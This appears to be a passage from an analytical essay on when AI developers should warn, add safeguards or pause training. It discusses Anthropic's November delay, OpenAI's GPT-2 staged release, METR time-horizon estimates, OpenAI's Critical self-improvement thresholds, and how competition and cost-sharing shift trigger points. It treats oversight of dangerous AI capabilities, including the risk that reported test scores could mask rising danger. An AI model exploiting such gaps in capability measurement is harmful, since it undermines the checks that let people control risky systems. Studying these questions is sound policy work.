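No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei said the aim was to meet a higher standard, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 additional employees moved to safety work. The delay came a few weeks after METR estimated a nearly twofold acceleration, but Amodei did not present the delay as a response to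 crossing that threshold.

### Warning too early or too late

People who worry about warning too early often cite GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model at first, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had accused it of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Much more capable text generators later became everyday products, which made the original caution look excessive to many people.

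This doesn't show that the staged release was a mistake. OpenAI had warned of possible misuse, not predicted a disaster, and it delayed the full model by only nine months. The episode also doesn't show how much credibility the company lost, because nobody can observe how people would have treated its later warnings if it hadn't warned about GPT-2. Research on tornado warnings, where false alarms are far more frequent, is mixed on whether they make people less responsive.

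Developers probably lose less credibility over early warnings when they state a probability and take a modest action. If a developer says there is a 10% chance that a model has a capability and announces two weeks of further tests, a negative result doesn't contradict the warning. If the developer instead announces that the model is too dangerous to release and then releases it unchanged, people have better reason to doubt the next warning.

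A late trigger point can leave too little time to prepare. About six months after its first High model in cybersecurity, OpenAI could not rule out that a model was Critical, and it needed several weeks to strengthen its safeguards for Astra. A developer that starts work only when a model is certainly dangerous has to stop everything else while it catches up.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, time horizons double every four months, and safeguards take two months to build. The developer must start building them when the true time horizon is about 28 hours. If a measurement may also be about 3.5 times too low, as the upper end of METR's interval for Sol's 11.3 hours implies, the trigger point has to be a measured time horizon of 8 hours. Sol would have passed it even by the method that gave the lowest figure. Its developer would then have started building safeguards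 for a model that METR did not consider far ahead of its rivals. Starting work on safeguards that early could be sensible, but passing the trigger point would be a poor reason to stop training.

One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement would give very late warning. It requires OpenAI to make progress at five times its 2024 rate for several months. Four months at that speed would produce 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The framework calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, the arrival of a superhuman research agent.

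### Who bears the costs

A developer that pauses unnecessarily loses sales and perhaps its lead, and needless safeguards burden its users as well. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra could interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits will also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. But if a developer wrongly clears a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

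A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore set its trigger points too high. In the earlier example, suppose the developer bears the full cost of every response but only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its trigger point for safeguards would rise from 6.7% to 67%, and a pause would never be worthwhile. If safeguards mostly inconvenience users, however, a developer that ignores users' losses may restrict a model too readily.

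Competition makes a pause less attractive because a developer loses more by pausing when rivals are close behind, and because its pause prevents less harm if a rival soon releases a similar model. If rivals would cause half of the extra harm anyway, the trigger point for a pause in the example doubles from 60% to 120%, so no evidence could justify one. Each developer might then carry on even though all of them would prefer to pause together.

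Both companies' policies take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

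Amodei called the November delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that competition doesn't always prevent a pause. It may not have hurt Anthropic commercially, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a one-day price change is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

Both companies now want rules that would apply to their rivals too. Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block training or release when a model reaches certain capabilities without corresponding safety improvements. OpenAI, which says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, has proposed shared capability limits that society could adjust as safety techniques improve.

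It suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. Until independent evaluators can run the tests themselves, a company could report scores within a shared limit while its models became more dangerous.
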